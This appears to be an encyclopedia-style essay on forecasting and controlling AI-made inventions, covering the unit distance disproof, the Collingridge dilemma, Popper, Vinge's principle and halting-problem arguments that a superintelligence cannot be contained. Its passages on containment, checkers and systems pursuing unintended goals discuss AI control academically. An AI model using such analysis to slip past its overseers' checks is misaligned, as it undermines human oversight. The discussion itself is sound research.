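# Anticipating and controlling innovations made by AI systems

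## What has to be anticipated, and what control would mean

AI systems now produce new mathematical proofs, algorithms, molecules, ways of breaking into software, and improvements to AI itself. Work on anticipating and controlling these innovations draws on forecasting, engineering, and an older literature about governing new technology. Anticipation means foreseeing what AI systems will invent, and control means having some power over what then happens to the invention. The two are easy to confuse, but a society can have much of one and little of the other.

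An AI system is built around a *model*, a computer program whose behaviour depends on a huge collection of numbers. During *training*, the program works through examples or practice problems while an automatic procedure gradually adjusts these numbers to improve the output. An *agent* is a model equipped to act over many steps, for instance by running code, reading the result and trying something else. Developers compare models on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable in existence at the time.

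### A result whose idea came from a machine

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can lie exactly distance 1 apart. If the points form a suitably scaled square grid, the number of pairs grows roughly as $n^{1+c/\log\log n}$ for a constant $c$. This is only slightly faster than $n$, because the extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better. Most specialists believed him, and for nearly 80 years nobody found one that did. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. The model's construction gives at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs for infinitely many $n$, for some fixed $\delta > 0$. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014.

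It is unusually clear who did what. Erdős posed the question, and OpenAI's staff included it in a collection of Erdős problems they were using to test whether models can contribute to research. The model was general-purpose and had no special training for mathematics. Erdős's grid rests on the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form $a+bi$ where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i$ is the square root of −1. The model had the idea of replacing them with an endless sequence of richer number systems, in which far more differences have length exactly 1. Nine outside mathematicians checked and shortened the argument. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, report that the model generated the mathematics in one shot and that people worked only on the exposition of that first version. Their own version is simpler, partly because Sawin saw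 that one prime number was enough where the model had used many.

An *AI-generated innovation* is a new technical result or method whose decisive idea came from an AI system, whether or not people set the goal. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) grades scientific autonomy from level 0, where AI is an ordinary calculating tool, to level 5, where a system picks important problems and pursues them without human intervention. A system well below level 5 can produce an AI-generated innovation, since it doesn't have to choose the problem itself.

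A chemist who has a model search the literature, and then has the idea herself, has used AI as a tool. Many cases between hers and the unit distance proof are disputed. An earlier AI found faster ways of multiplying small matrices. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) describes it as a search engine for spaces too vast for human intuition, and one can argue that the decisive idea in such work was the way people set up the search. Other cases are plainly mixed. A table in *Extremal Chowla sets and their linear analogues* (2026) shows that the AI system supplied several key proof ideas, while the mathematician chose the object of study and supplied or repaired much of the harder number theory. In April 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) held that there was no generally accepted case of an AI making a mathematical discovery on its own,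 outside searches through a predetermined space, because a sceptic could always credit the people using the tool. The unit distance result made that position hard to defend a month later.

Under the US patent office's current rule, *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (USPTO, 2025), only a natural person can be an inventor, and an AI system is a tool however much it contributed. This determines whom a patent application may name as the inventor, but it is little help with anticipating innovations. For that, it matters whether the idea came from a person or a model, because a person who has an idea understands it before anyone can use it, while a model's idea may be available to use before anyone understands it.

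OpenAI planned to build a capable reasoning model, but nobody there planned the link it found between number theory and the geometry of the plane, or what number theorists will now do with that link in neighbouring problems. A *second-order development* is a technology or technique that follows from what AI systems invent, as distinct from the AI systems people set out to build. Such a surprise is welcome in geometry, but it would be a security problem if the model had instead found a way to break into widely used software.

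### What a forecast can get right

On 16 April 2026 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website on Erdős's problems, put the unit distance problem on a list of the ten best. He writes in the paper by Alon and colleagues that he believed AI would eventually make some progress on at least a couple of the ten, but he did not expect that progress to come only about a month later.

Bloom's forecast was right about the *kind* of innovation, an AI advance on a serious and well-studied problem, but wrong about the *timing*. He had no forecast of its *content*, and experts commonly but mistakenly thought the conjecture was true. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist and another of the nine, misheard the news on a call and spent an evening adjusting to the idea that a model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it was a disproof, because he found it easier to imagine a machine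 getting lucky with a counterexample than having a major new idea.

Bloom also explains why people had missed the construction. A good mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove the conjecture even though Erdős had said he believed it, persist with unfamiliar number systems, and know enough about a distant field to see that existing theory could complete the proof. Each of these is unlikely, and one person doing all of them is much less likely. In hindsight, the construction seems to him a natural extension of the old grid. But hindsight is a poor guide to what anyone could have foreseen, because a forecaster who correctly predicted the content of the construction would already have had most of the proof.

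For many purposes, though, knowing the kind of innovation to expect is enough. A company that expects AI systems to find flaws in its software can hire people to repair them without knowing which flaws will turn up. With a rough idea of the timing, it can also decide when to hire.

### Four forms of control

*Control* here means the power to select, delay, limit or undo an innovation or its use. To select is to choose which problems a system works on and which of its results go forward, as OpenAI's staff did when they assembled their list. To delay is to hold back a result, or a whole line of research, until people have examined it. In the 1970s biologists paused the first experiments in recombining DNA while experts assessed the danger, then resumed under stricter laboratory rules. The law-review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* treats the episode as a case where knowledge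 was very weak and control strong. To limit is to restrict who may use an innovation, for what, or on what scale. To undo is to withdraw it and repair its effects. A regulator can order a drug off the shelves, but the recipe stays in the literature, and nobody can recall a theorem either.

The motor car shows that a technology can be brought under some control with little foresight. Hansard (1908), the record of the British Parliament, reports that in July 1908 the MP Harold Cox asked the government to consider banning from public roads any vehicle capable of more than 15 miles an hour on the level. He complained that fast cars stirred up dust and destroyed the road surface. The more serious problem turned out to be the exhaust, which the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit identified in the 1950s as the source of Los Angeles smog. Regulators eventually got exhaust pollution under a fair degree of control,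 though millions of dirty cars were already on the road by then. They did not need to predict what engines manufacturers would design next, because the pollutants were known substances that instruments could measure whatever the engine.

The same exhaust contains carbon dioxide. Scientists have understood for more than a century the basic mechanism by which it warms the climate. They had also confirmed, two or three decades before politicians took up the issue, that the effect could be large. The foresight was good, but control was missing because powerful interests opposed it.

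### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge gave the best-known account of why people can seldom both foresee a technology's effects and control them, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. According to Croy's (1996) reconstruction of the argument in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know that it has or will have harmful effects and are able to change it. Early in a technology's life, they can change it but do not know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, control has become, in Collingridge's words, "costly and slow". His example was the car, whose design was easy to alter in 1908, when nobody could have foreseen leaded petrol or what driving would do to the air.

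*Entrenchment* makes control slow. Other technologies, and people's habits and livelihoods, come to depend on the new technology, so changing it means changing them too. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment guided by over 100 experts, describes a related present-day problem called the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early on AI may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence leave society exposed in the meantime.

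Collingridge gave up on prediction but still saw a way to control technology through *corrigibility*, which means making decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* sets out the advice that follows, which is to keep several options open, prefer many small units to a few large ones, choose low fixed costs when the cost of a remedy is unknown, and move in small steps. His warning signs of an inflexible technology were long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on special infrastructure. These signs seem to fit the systems that produce inventions better than they fit the inventions. A large AI data centre has all four, while the code or proof it produces has none, yet can be harder to take back once published than a power station.

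Croy's sharper complaint is that keeping choices reversible requires the kind of prediction Collingridge had ruled out. Reversibility costs money, and no developer can spend the whole budget on finding and fixing errors, so deciding how much to spend takes some estimate of how frequent and severe the errors will be. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, let alone the cost of the damage. The advice to "keep your options open" has the same problem, because every decision closes some options and opens others, and developers need a view about which are worth having. Croy concludes more modestly that, since prediction is a matter of degree, developers should make sure some of the alternatives they pursue are easy to correct.

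The objection succeeds if Collingridge's position assumes that we know nothing about the future. It is much weaker once we distinguish the kind, timing and content of what we anticipate. Someone deciding how much to give up for reversibility needs to know roughly what kinds of error are likely and how bad they could be, but not their exact content.

History also counts against the strongest form of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points to decades of success in controlling pollution, and to civil aviation, where engineers could not calculate every path to disaster and so built in layers of redundancy. New technologies often do harm through old mechanisms. A new molecule designed by an AI system, for example, still has to act through chemistry, and toxicologists know where to look. Control has been slower and more contentious where the mechanism of harm was new, or where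 the harm depended on how people responded to a versatile new capability. It has also gone badly where one name covered a loose set of activities, because the rules then failed to cover the right ones. The article lists artificial intelligence as an example. Even where control can catch up with a technology, letting it lag works only if nothing irreversible happens in the meantime.

### When the inventor is fast and easy to copy

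Collingridge and his critics both assumed that people would have some years to watch a technology spread and learn from it. With the car, that period lasted about half a century. An inventor that works at machine speed shortens it, a worry that the mathematician Norbert Wiener raised as early as 1960.

Copying matters at least as much. A trained model is a file, and its owner can run as many copies as the available computers allow. Getting Bloom's improbable combination of knowledge, stubbornness and free time then depends largely on how many attempts somebody is willing to pay for. This ability is also no longer confined to one owner. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system of many cooperating agents running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. After OpenAI's unit distance result came out, the system's developers gave it the same problem without internet access. Over 15 rounds of exploration,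 carrying forward partial results, objections and failed attempts, it produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's solution.

The developers knew when they chose the problem that it had already been solved, which helps. Gowers thinks that just being told to look for a counterexample would have been a valuable hint, since it had never occurred to him to try. The rerun is therefore weaker evidence than a second discovery made without knowledge of the first. Even so, it came within four months of OpenAI's announcement and used a competitor's model. If a developer delays or limits its own result, the effect may last only until competitors reach the same result.

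Unlike a human mathematician, an AI model can be copied and run on the same problem many times. After checking the proof, OpenAI ran its models on the problem again with varying amounts of computing power and measured how often they succeeded. Forecasters can use such reruns to estimate how likely a discovery was and how much computing it took, but so far only once they know which discovery to look for.

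All of these ideas are hardest to apply when an AI system invents a system that is better at inventing. *AI R&D automation* is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce AI systems. When the improved systems help build still better ones, which then do the same, the loop is called *recursive self-improvement*. Some parts of this work are more automated than others. *ZGCM-1* (2026) rates the autonomy of the AI used to develop a mathematical model on a five-level scale. Running experiments and deploying the model reached level 4, at which AI plans and carries out work independently within objectives that people set. Designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms was at level 2. These ratings are the developers' own judgements about a single project. As AI does a larger share of such work, it becomes harder to distinguish the system people planned from the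 inventions nobody planned, because each new system is partly an invention of the one before.

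## Arguments that AI-made innovation cannot be predicted

Bloom did not foresee the unit distance construction, but that does not show that nobody could have made a better forecast. Several writers have argued more strongly that no forecaster, however skilled, could succeed. Most of their arguments predate current AI systems, and each proves something, though usually less than its conclusion suggests.

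### Tomorrow's knowledge

The philosopher of science Karl Popper published the oldest of these arguments in 1957, in the preface to his book *The Poverty of Historicism*. Historicism was his name for the belief that history follows laws from which a social science could work out the future. Marxism was his best-known target. The argument has five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
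2. Rational or scientific methods cannot predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for prediction.
5. Therefore historicism has an aim it cannot reach, and it collapses.

An AI-generated innovation is new knowledge, so step 2, if sound, applies to it directly. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes Popper's short defence of step 2: "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could state a future discovery now would already have made it.

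Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's claim is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that nobody has yet, then nobody can have it now. The article gives the example of a professor who tells his class that they will miss some exam questions, because nobody can answer a question they don't know the answer to. His reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any questions the students can't answer. Similarly, Popper's definition doesn't show that there will be any unforeseeable discoveries. It only means that a discovery stops counting as future knowledge once somebody foresees it.

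One can defend Popper by pointing to the many past discoveries that nobody anticipated. His critic accepts this and expects it to continue, but objects that it makes the argument an induction from experience, when Popper had promised logic. Popper's own defence was a longer proof, published in 1982, that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results. The intuition is that a machine could work out today what its calculation will deliver tomorrow only by finishing the calculation today. This proof does not depend on a particular definition of knowledge.

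The argument, however, applies only to predicting *oneself*. It doesn't rule out a fast machine working out what a slower one will find, or a developer running a model privately in June and learning what the public will learn in September. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper extended the conclusion to whole societies, which cannot scientifically predict their own future states of knowledge. This seems right for a society as a whole, because somebody has to make the discovery first, but one group can be ahead of another. A software company that runs a model on its own code before any attacker does has, strictly speaking, discovered the flaws rather than predicted them, but it still gets most of what it wanted from a prediction.

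The critic mentions but does not pursue another reply to Popper, which is more useful for AI. At the beginning of the twentieth century, some people predicted television without understanding how to make a set. They were right about the kind of innovation but knew almost nothing about its content. Popper's step 2 does not rule out such predictions, because "people will send moving pictures over long distances" is not part of the knowledge of how to do it. Popper himself accepted limits of this sort. He wrote that his argument refutes historical prediction only to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences events, and that it leaves room for conditional predictions of the form "if X happens, Y will happen".

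On timing, Popper also objected that people confuse trends with laws. A law of physics holds everywhere, while a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produced it. Anyone who extends a curve of AI performance into next year should therefore state the conditions the forecast depends on. One such forecast is that if spending on computers keeps growing at the present rate, systems will reach a certain level by a certain year. Others can then check whether the condition holds. So the argument is strong against forecasts of content, fairly weak against forecasts of timing, and very weak against forecasts of kind.

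Popper advised changing society piecemeal, pursuing one specific goal at a time so that people can notice and correct unintended effects. Collingridge's corrigibility is much the same idea applied to technology.

### Predicting something cleverer than oneself

For Popper it makes no difference who or what has the new idea. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that a very capable inventor raises an extra barrier. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, defines unpredictability as our inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which actions a system will take to reach its objectives, even when we know the objectives. He then offers a proof for *superintelligence*, meaning a system smarter than any person:

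1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. That makes the person as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But by definition no person is that smart, so the supposition is false.

The weak step in the proof is from "can predict its decisions" to "is as smart", because people can predict with help. Somebody who owns a second copy of a program can run it on the same input, with any random choices fixed in advance, and learn every decision the original will make without becoming any smarter. A reader's comment on *Vinge's Principle*, an article on the AI theory reference site Arbital, makes a similar point about Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. In principle, a person could work through all of Deep Blue's computations on paper, very slowly. Defenders of the proof could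 reply that the person and the copy *together* are as smart as the superintelligence. Even if they are, there is no contradiction, because the definition only compared the superintelligence with people. *Vinge's Principle* avoids the problem by specifying prediction "without machine aid".

The proof also rules out only perfect prediction, so it is compatible with a predictor who is right 95% of the time. A club player can guess many of a grandmaster's moves, including nearly all the forced recaptures, without being nearly as strong.

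That figure is not very reassuring, because the errors will not be random. If the club player played whatever move she predicted the grandmaster would play, and still played worse than the grandmaster, the moves she failed to predict must account for the difference. In research, the failed predictions are likely to involve the new ideas, which a forecaster most wants to know about.

People who are less capable than an AI system in some field, and who work without its help, cannot predict all of its choices in that field. They will tend to miss the choices that explain its advantage. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can still be better than random. He suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise grows with the difference in intelligence.

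*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* reworks the proof to treat unpredictability as a matter of degree. To act well in a complicated environment, an agent needs a good internal model of it, and more intelligent agents generally have better models. Predicting an agent means reproducing what it derives from its model, which nobody can fully do with a worse one. To the objection that a less intelligent predictor might get by with a simpler or faster model, the essay replies that the more intelligent agent will have come under more pressure to be simple and fast, and that artificial neural networks already run much faster than brains. This reply seems fair, but a predictor needs to match only the part of the model that matters to the decision at hand. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect prediction to get harder as the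 gap in intelligence widens, but much weaker reason to think it impossible.

A system can also surprise people without being smarter than they are. Yampolskiy quotes a passage from Arbital about systems that search a part of the space of possibilities that people handle badly. Such a system can be less capable than people overall and still find strategies nobody expected. This may describe the unit distance result better than superintelligence does, since the model need not be a better mathematician than Gowers to have found a construction he didn't foresee.

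The same literature survey also gives some reasons for optimism about prediction. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld studied cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. In some of these, the only way to find the exact future pattern is to run the rules step by step. They found that such systems can still be predictable at a coarser level, where one description covers a block of cells and ignores the small details. This is only an analogy for AI systems, but it shows that something can be predictable in outline even when its details are not. Well-tested science can also rule out some innovations in advance. For example, no agent, however clever, should be able to turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemical reagents.

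### Knowing the result but not the steps

*Vinge's principle* holds that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Deep Blue's programmers, for example, did not know its next move, but they knew that it would try to win. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and others have built a theory on this difference between predicting an agent's moves and predicting its goal. The principle is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who tried early in his career to write about a human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the attempt, telling Vinge in a letter that neither he nor anyone else could write that story.

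Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* offers a more hopeful view of prediction. The term means being unsure which steps a more capable agent will take but fairly sure of the result it will reach. As a chess program improves, an observer gets worse at guessing its moves but better at guessing who will win. The effect disappears in very simple, closed games such as noughts and crosses, where people already know the best play.

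Chess ratings show how far apart the two kinds of confidence can be. A player rated $D$ points above an opponent has an expected score of

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}},$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. For a gap of 800 points this gives $1/(1+10^{-2})$, or about 0.99. Now suppose that an observer can guess each of the stronger player's moves with probability 0.4, and that the player makes 40 moves. If the guesses are independent, the chance of getting the whole game right is $0.4^{40}$, roughly 1 in $10^{16}$. The observer knows almost exactly how the match will turn out and has no hope of writing down the game.

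A thought experiment on Arbital shows that an observer's confidence about the result is not contained in their guesses about the moves. At every turn, the observer gives each legal move a probability of being Deep Blue's choice. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves by drawing at random from those probabilities. The observer's predictions for any single turn are therefore the same for both players, yet the observer expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A very odd move from Deep Blue also probably means that its search has found something good, while one from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

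When an AI system takes an unfamiliar step in its research, its supervisors often can't tell from the step alone whether it is an error or the best idea in the work. They also need some estimate of the system's competence.

*Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a friend driving Yudkowsky to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict a single turn but confidently predicts the arrival, which requires knowing that the friend wants him to catch the flight and can find the way. One commenter saw nothing remarkable in this, since a thermostat set to 20°C allows the same kind of prediction. You can predict the room's temperature next month without knowing when the heating will come on. The commenter seems to be right, and the thermostat shows clearly what such predictions require. You have to know the setting, and the heater has to be strong enough for the weather.

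AI-generated innovations often fail to meet one of these conditions. A chess rating summarizes many games against comparable opponents, but in April 2026 Bloom could not have used such a record to judge whether a model was strong enough for the unit distance problem. Although the goal was clear, the model's competence was uncertain, so the result was as hard to predict as the steps. Something closer to a rating is possible where tasks are numerous and similar, as with finding flaws in ordinary software. The goal can also be uncertain, because developers cannot simply write one into a trained system, and the system may end up pursuing something other than what they intended.

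Even when both conditions hold, they don't make side effects predictable. The observer can predict the winner with probability 0.99, but not how many pawns will be left on the board. Yudkowsky can count on reaching the airport, but he can't say whether his friend will speed past a school on the way. Suppose we divide an outcome into the part $g$ that the system aims at and the part $s$ that it ignores. A more capable system makes $g$ more certain but not $s$, because $s$ depends on the route, which the observer cannot predict. It may well make $s$ less certain, because a stronger system can use routes that nobody has tried before and whose side effects nobody has seen.

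The unpredictable part may be harmful on average. Yampolskiy observes that endless paths lead to any desirable state of the world, and that the great majority of them are unsafe or otherwise undesirable. If a chemist asks for a molecule that binds tightly to some protein, and the system is good at finding one, the chemist can expect tight binding, but not low toxicity unless the goal includes it. Adding the avoidance of known side effects to the goal helps with those effects, but not with the ones nobody thought of.

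Vinge's principle also means, as Arbital explains, that the builder of a more capable successor has to approve its design without knowing exactly what the successor will observe, what internal state it will be in or what it will do, so the approval cannot rest on a list of expected actions. The theory of *tiling agents*, a mathematical study of agents that build other agents like themselves, allows the successor's actions to appear only inside quantifiers, that is, in statements beginning "for every action the successor might take". For example, the programmers of a chess engine can show from the way it searches, without knowing any of its moves, that every move it plays will be legal and will be the one its search rated best.

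In AI R&D automation, the people who approve a new model are in the same position as the builder in the theory. The properties they can prove this way tend to be modest ones, such as legality. Nobody has a precise definition of "does no serious harm", and a trained model consists of numbers, with no readable search procedure to reason about. According to Arbital, researchers were only slowly starting to formalize this kind of reasoning.

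### What the halting problem rules out

There is an old limit on proofs about everything a program might do. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no general procedure can take an arbitrary program and its input and decide whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. This is the *halting problem*, and computer scientists call such problems *undecidable*. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, use it to argue that people cannot contain a superintelligence even in principle. A journal published their paper in 2021. The proof is short:

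1. Suppose a procedure called Harm always finishes and correctly decides whether a given program will harm people when it runs on a given input.
2. Take any program $T$ and any input $I$. Write a new program that first runs $T$ on $I$, with no effect on the outside world, and then commits some harmful act.
3. The new program reaches the harmful act only if $T$ stops. So it harms people exactly when $T$ stops on $I$.
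4. Applying Harm to the new program would therefore reveal whether $T$ stops. Since this works for every $T$ and $I$, Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

They then assume that a superintelligence could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input, and they conclude that containment is impossible too. They also cite *Rice's theorem*, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what it does has a given non-trivial property, meaning one that some programs have and others don't. One consequence, they argue, is that people might be unable to decide whether a superintelligent machine has already arrived.

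The proof has little to do with AI or harm. If we replace the harmful act with printing the word "hello", the same steps prove that no general procedure can tell which programs print "hello". Alfonseca and colleagues note that people run billions of programs on connected machines without any formal guarantee of safety. Software engineers have worked under this limit for decades. The theorem rules out a procedure that covers every program, always gives an answer and is never wrong, but engineers can still do a lot with procedures that don't meet all three conditions.

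Engineers can give up trying to cover every program. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), a generally pessimistic work, notes that the undecidability proof holds only for arbitrary programs. Engineers do verify restricted ones, for example in train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that even tiny programs can be hard to analyze, using the example of *busy beavers*, small machines that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. When they wrote, about 40 of the machines with five states were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof, although the general problem remains undecidable.

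A checker can also err on the side of caution by allowing only programs it has proved safe and blocking everything else, including many harmless programs. Given a precise definition of harm, such a checker never lets a harmful program through, even though the halting problem is undecidable. It does not meet the definition of containment that Alfonseca and colleagues use, which requires a strategy to stop the machine when there is reason to predict harm and to let it act otherwise. Their impossibility result depends heavily on the requirement to let the machine act. The cautious checker also blocks useful work, and for a very capable system it might block nearly all of it.

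Testing is also possible. To find out whether a program does a certain thing within its first million steps, one can run it in isolation for a million steps and observe it. This gives evidence about the inputs tried and weaker evidence about other inputs, as is usual in engineering.

Alfonseca and colleagues reply that restricted programs would not be useful, because people would want a superintelligence for problems like epidemics and poverty, which require general-purpose programs with powerful sensors and the whole world as input. This is a serious point about what restrictions would sacrifice, but it does not follow from the theorem. They also assume that the inventor must be restricted, when people can often check the product instead. A proof written in a formal language, for example, is a finite text that a computer can check line by line, regardless of where it came from. The difficulty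 returns when the product is itself a program, or a molecule whose effects depend on a living body.

### When understanding comes too late

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that even if people could comprehend any machine they make "sooner or later", they might not do so within the time it takes the machine to do its work. Their criticism of the machine could then remain ineffective until long after it had ceased to matter. This argument, which rests on machine speed, does not require a proof that prediction is impossible. Wiener had in mind the draughts-playing programs of the day, which after 10 to 20 hours of play and training could beat the people who had programmed them.

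Wiener did not think that an off switch solves this, because an operator with the power to stop a fast machine may not know when to use it. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has healthy muscles but cannot stand up because he gets no information from them about the position of his body. In Wiener's example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output. He may be bankrupt, with a vast stock of unsaleable bottles, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

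Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written the best-known draughts program, replied in the same journal that September. In extracts quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine has no will and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He kept to this view, calling the field neither a myth nor a threat to man in *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962) and writing of Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation" in later comments under the heading *The Future of Automatic Machinery*.

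In 1960, Samuel argued reasonably that machines have no will, but this hardly addresses Wiener's point about how long people take to understand what a machine is doing. Even if everything in a machine's output is implicit in its input, people may take a long time to find it, as they took centuries to find the theorems implicit in the axioms of geometry. A programmer can write every rule a program follows and still lose a game to it. Samuel's position is also weaker on its own terms today, because the people who train a modern model do not specify in advance the rules it will follow, and they find out only later what it can do.

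Wiener's argument depends on the consequences arriving before anyone can intervene. The unit distance proof also came faster than people could digest it, but the delay while nine mathematicians studied it did no harm. A company can likewise keep a new molecule in the laboratory until someone has studied it. In such cases, how fast an AI system invents matters less than how fast its inventions come into use, which people have more control over.

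MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, apply the worry to science and technology as a whole. They argue that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate, they compress the years from 1925 to 2025 into ten. The first test of an atomic bomb then comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. People would not speed up along with the technology, so a closer comparison is a normal century in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed schedules. The US drug regulator must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and at ten times the pace, those 15 days would bring as much progress as five months do now.

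The calculation starts from the growth of research effort. By their estimate, better and more efficient models multiply the total effort of AI systems by about 10 a year, and additional computers for running them by another 2.5. That makes 25-fold growth a year, against at most 4% for human researchers. They then use a standard model from the economics of growth,

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \alpha S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta},$$

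in which $A$ is the level of technology, $\dot A/A$ its growth rate, $S$ the amount of research effort and $\alpha$ a constant. The exponent $\lambda = 0.75$ reflects the fact that researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent $\beta = 2.4$ reflects the fact that people find the easy ideas first, so each advance makes the next one harder.

If effort grows at 4% a year, technology in this model improves steadily at $0.75 \times 4\% / 2.4 = 1.25\%$ a year. For progress to be ten times as fast, effort must immediately jump by a factor of $10^{1/0.75}$, about 21.5, and then grow by 40% a year. Ten years of that growth multiplies effort by about another 29, so the total increase is roughly 620-fold. In the conservative scenario, AI effort grows fivefold a year once it has matched that of human researchers. Over ten years it grows by a factor of $5^{10}$,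 about ten million, which is far more than the 620-fold increase needed and results in about three centuries of progress in the decade.

The weakest assumption is that $S$ counts only thinking. Research also takes laboratories, pilot plants and experiments that nobody can speed up, such as drug trials in people. If these do not grow along with the thinking, each addition of thinking will achieve less. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss this problem, and in a note they try a formula in which the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of effort, so every doubling of effort adds the same amount to the growth rate. With ten million times the effort, technology grows at 19.6% a year, which is still 13 times the current 1.5%. But this leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and they admit that when it is included the case "no longer seems clear". The 19.6% also applies only once effort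 has reached its full level. If effort climbs at a steady rate over the decade, the same formula gives average growth of between 10% and 11% a year, or about 70 years of progress in ten.

People who expect a large acceleration have several replies. Overall progress is an average over many fields, so fast progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could make up for slower fields, although it would not necessarily bring a new drug sooner. Because AI would make thinking abundant, researchers could design each experiment extremely well and learn more from existing data. People, and later robots, could also run many more experiments. These replies make a large acceleration quite plausible, but they don't establish its size, which depends on how far thinking can replace experiments in each field.

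None of the arguments from Popper onwards rules out forecasting which fields will see frequent AI-made innovations first. These should be fields where reasoning and simulation are enough, followed by those that need slow or expensive experiments. Measurement is needed to establish how much AI is speeding up research now. If the pace rose tenfold, a development that forecasters had correctly placed 20 years away at the old pace would arrive in two years, and a regulator who had planned on 20 years would have only two to prepare.

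## The kinds of surprise to prepare for

Nobody can list what AI systems will discover next year, but we can look at the discoveries that have already surprised people and ask what they had failed to foresee. Sometimes it was the answer to a question, sometimes how a system reached a goal people had set, and sometimes what a harmless tool could do when other people used it. The right response depends on the kind of surprise. If a belief in mathematics turns out to be mistaken, people need a list of everything that depends on it, but if a program cheats on its test, they need a better test.

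### An unexpected answer

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly in graphics, simulations and AI. The school method takes eight multiplications of single numbers for two 2-by-2 matrices and about $n^3$ for two $n$-by-$n$ matrices, so it has *exponent* 3. In 1969 Volker Strassen reportedly set out to prove that eight was the minimum. According to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021), he couldn't find a proof and eventually realized that seven are enough. His method also works on a large matrix cut into four blocks, and then on the blocks inside those blocks. Each doubling of $n$ then multiplies the work by 7 instead of 8, which gives an exponent of $\log_2 7$, or about 2.807.

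The matrix multiplication exponent, written $\omega$, is the lowest exponent of $n$ that the operation count of any method for multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices can approach. It cannot be below 2, because the answer has $n^2$ entries. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying matrices with $n = 1{,}024$ (ten doublings from 1) would require about 1.07 billion multiplications with exponent 3, 282 million with Strassen's method, and one million with exponent 2.

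Many researchers expected the true exponent of matrix multiplication to be 2. The entry *Matrix Multiplication* in an online collection of open problems, last verified on 10 August 2026, lists 2 as the conjectured value and 2.371339 as the best exponent proved by then. In Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024), the computer scientist François Le Gall called the gains since 1987 "small" and "extremely difficult to obtain".

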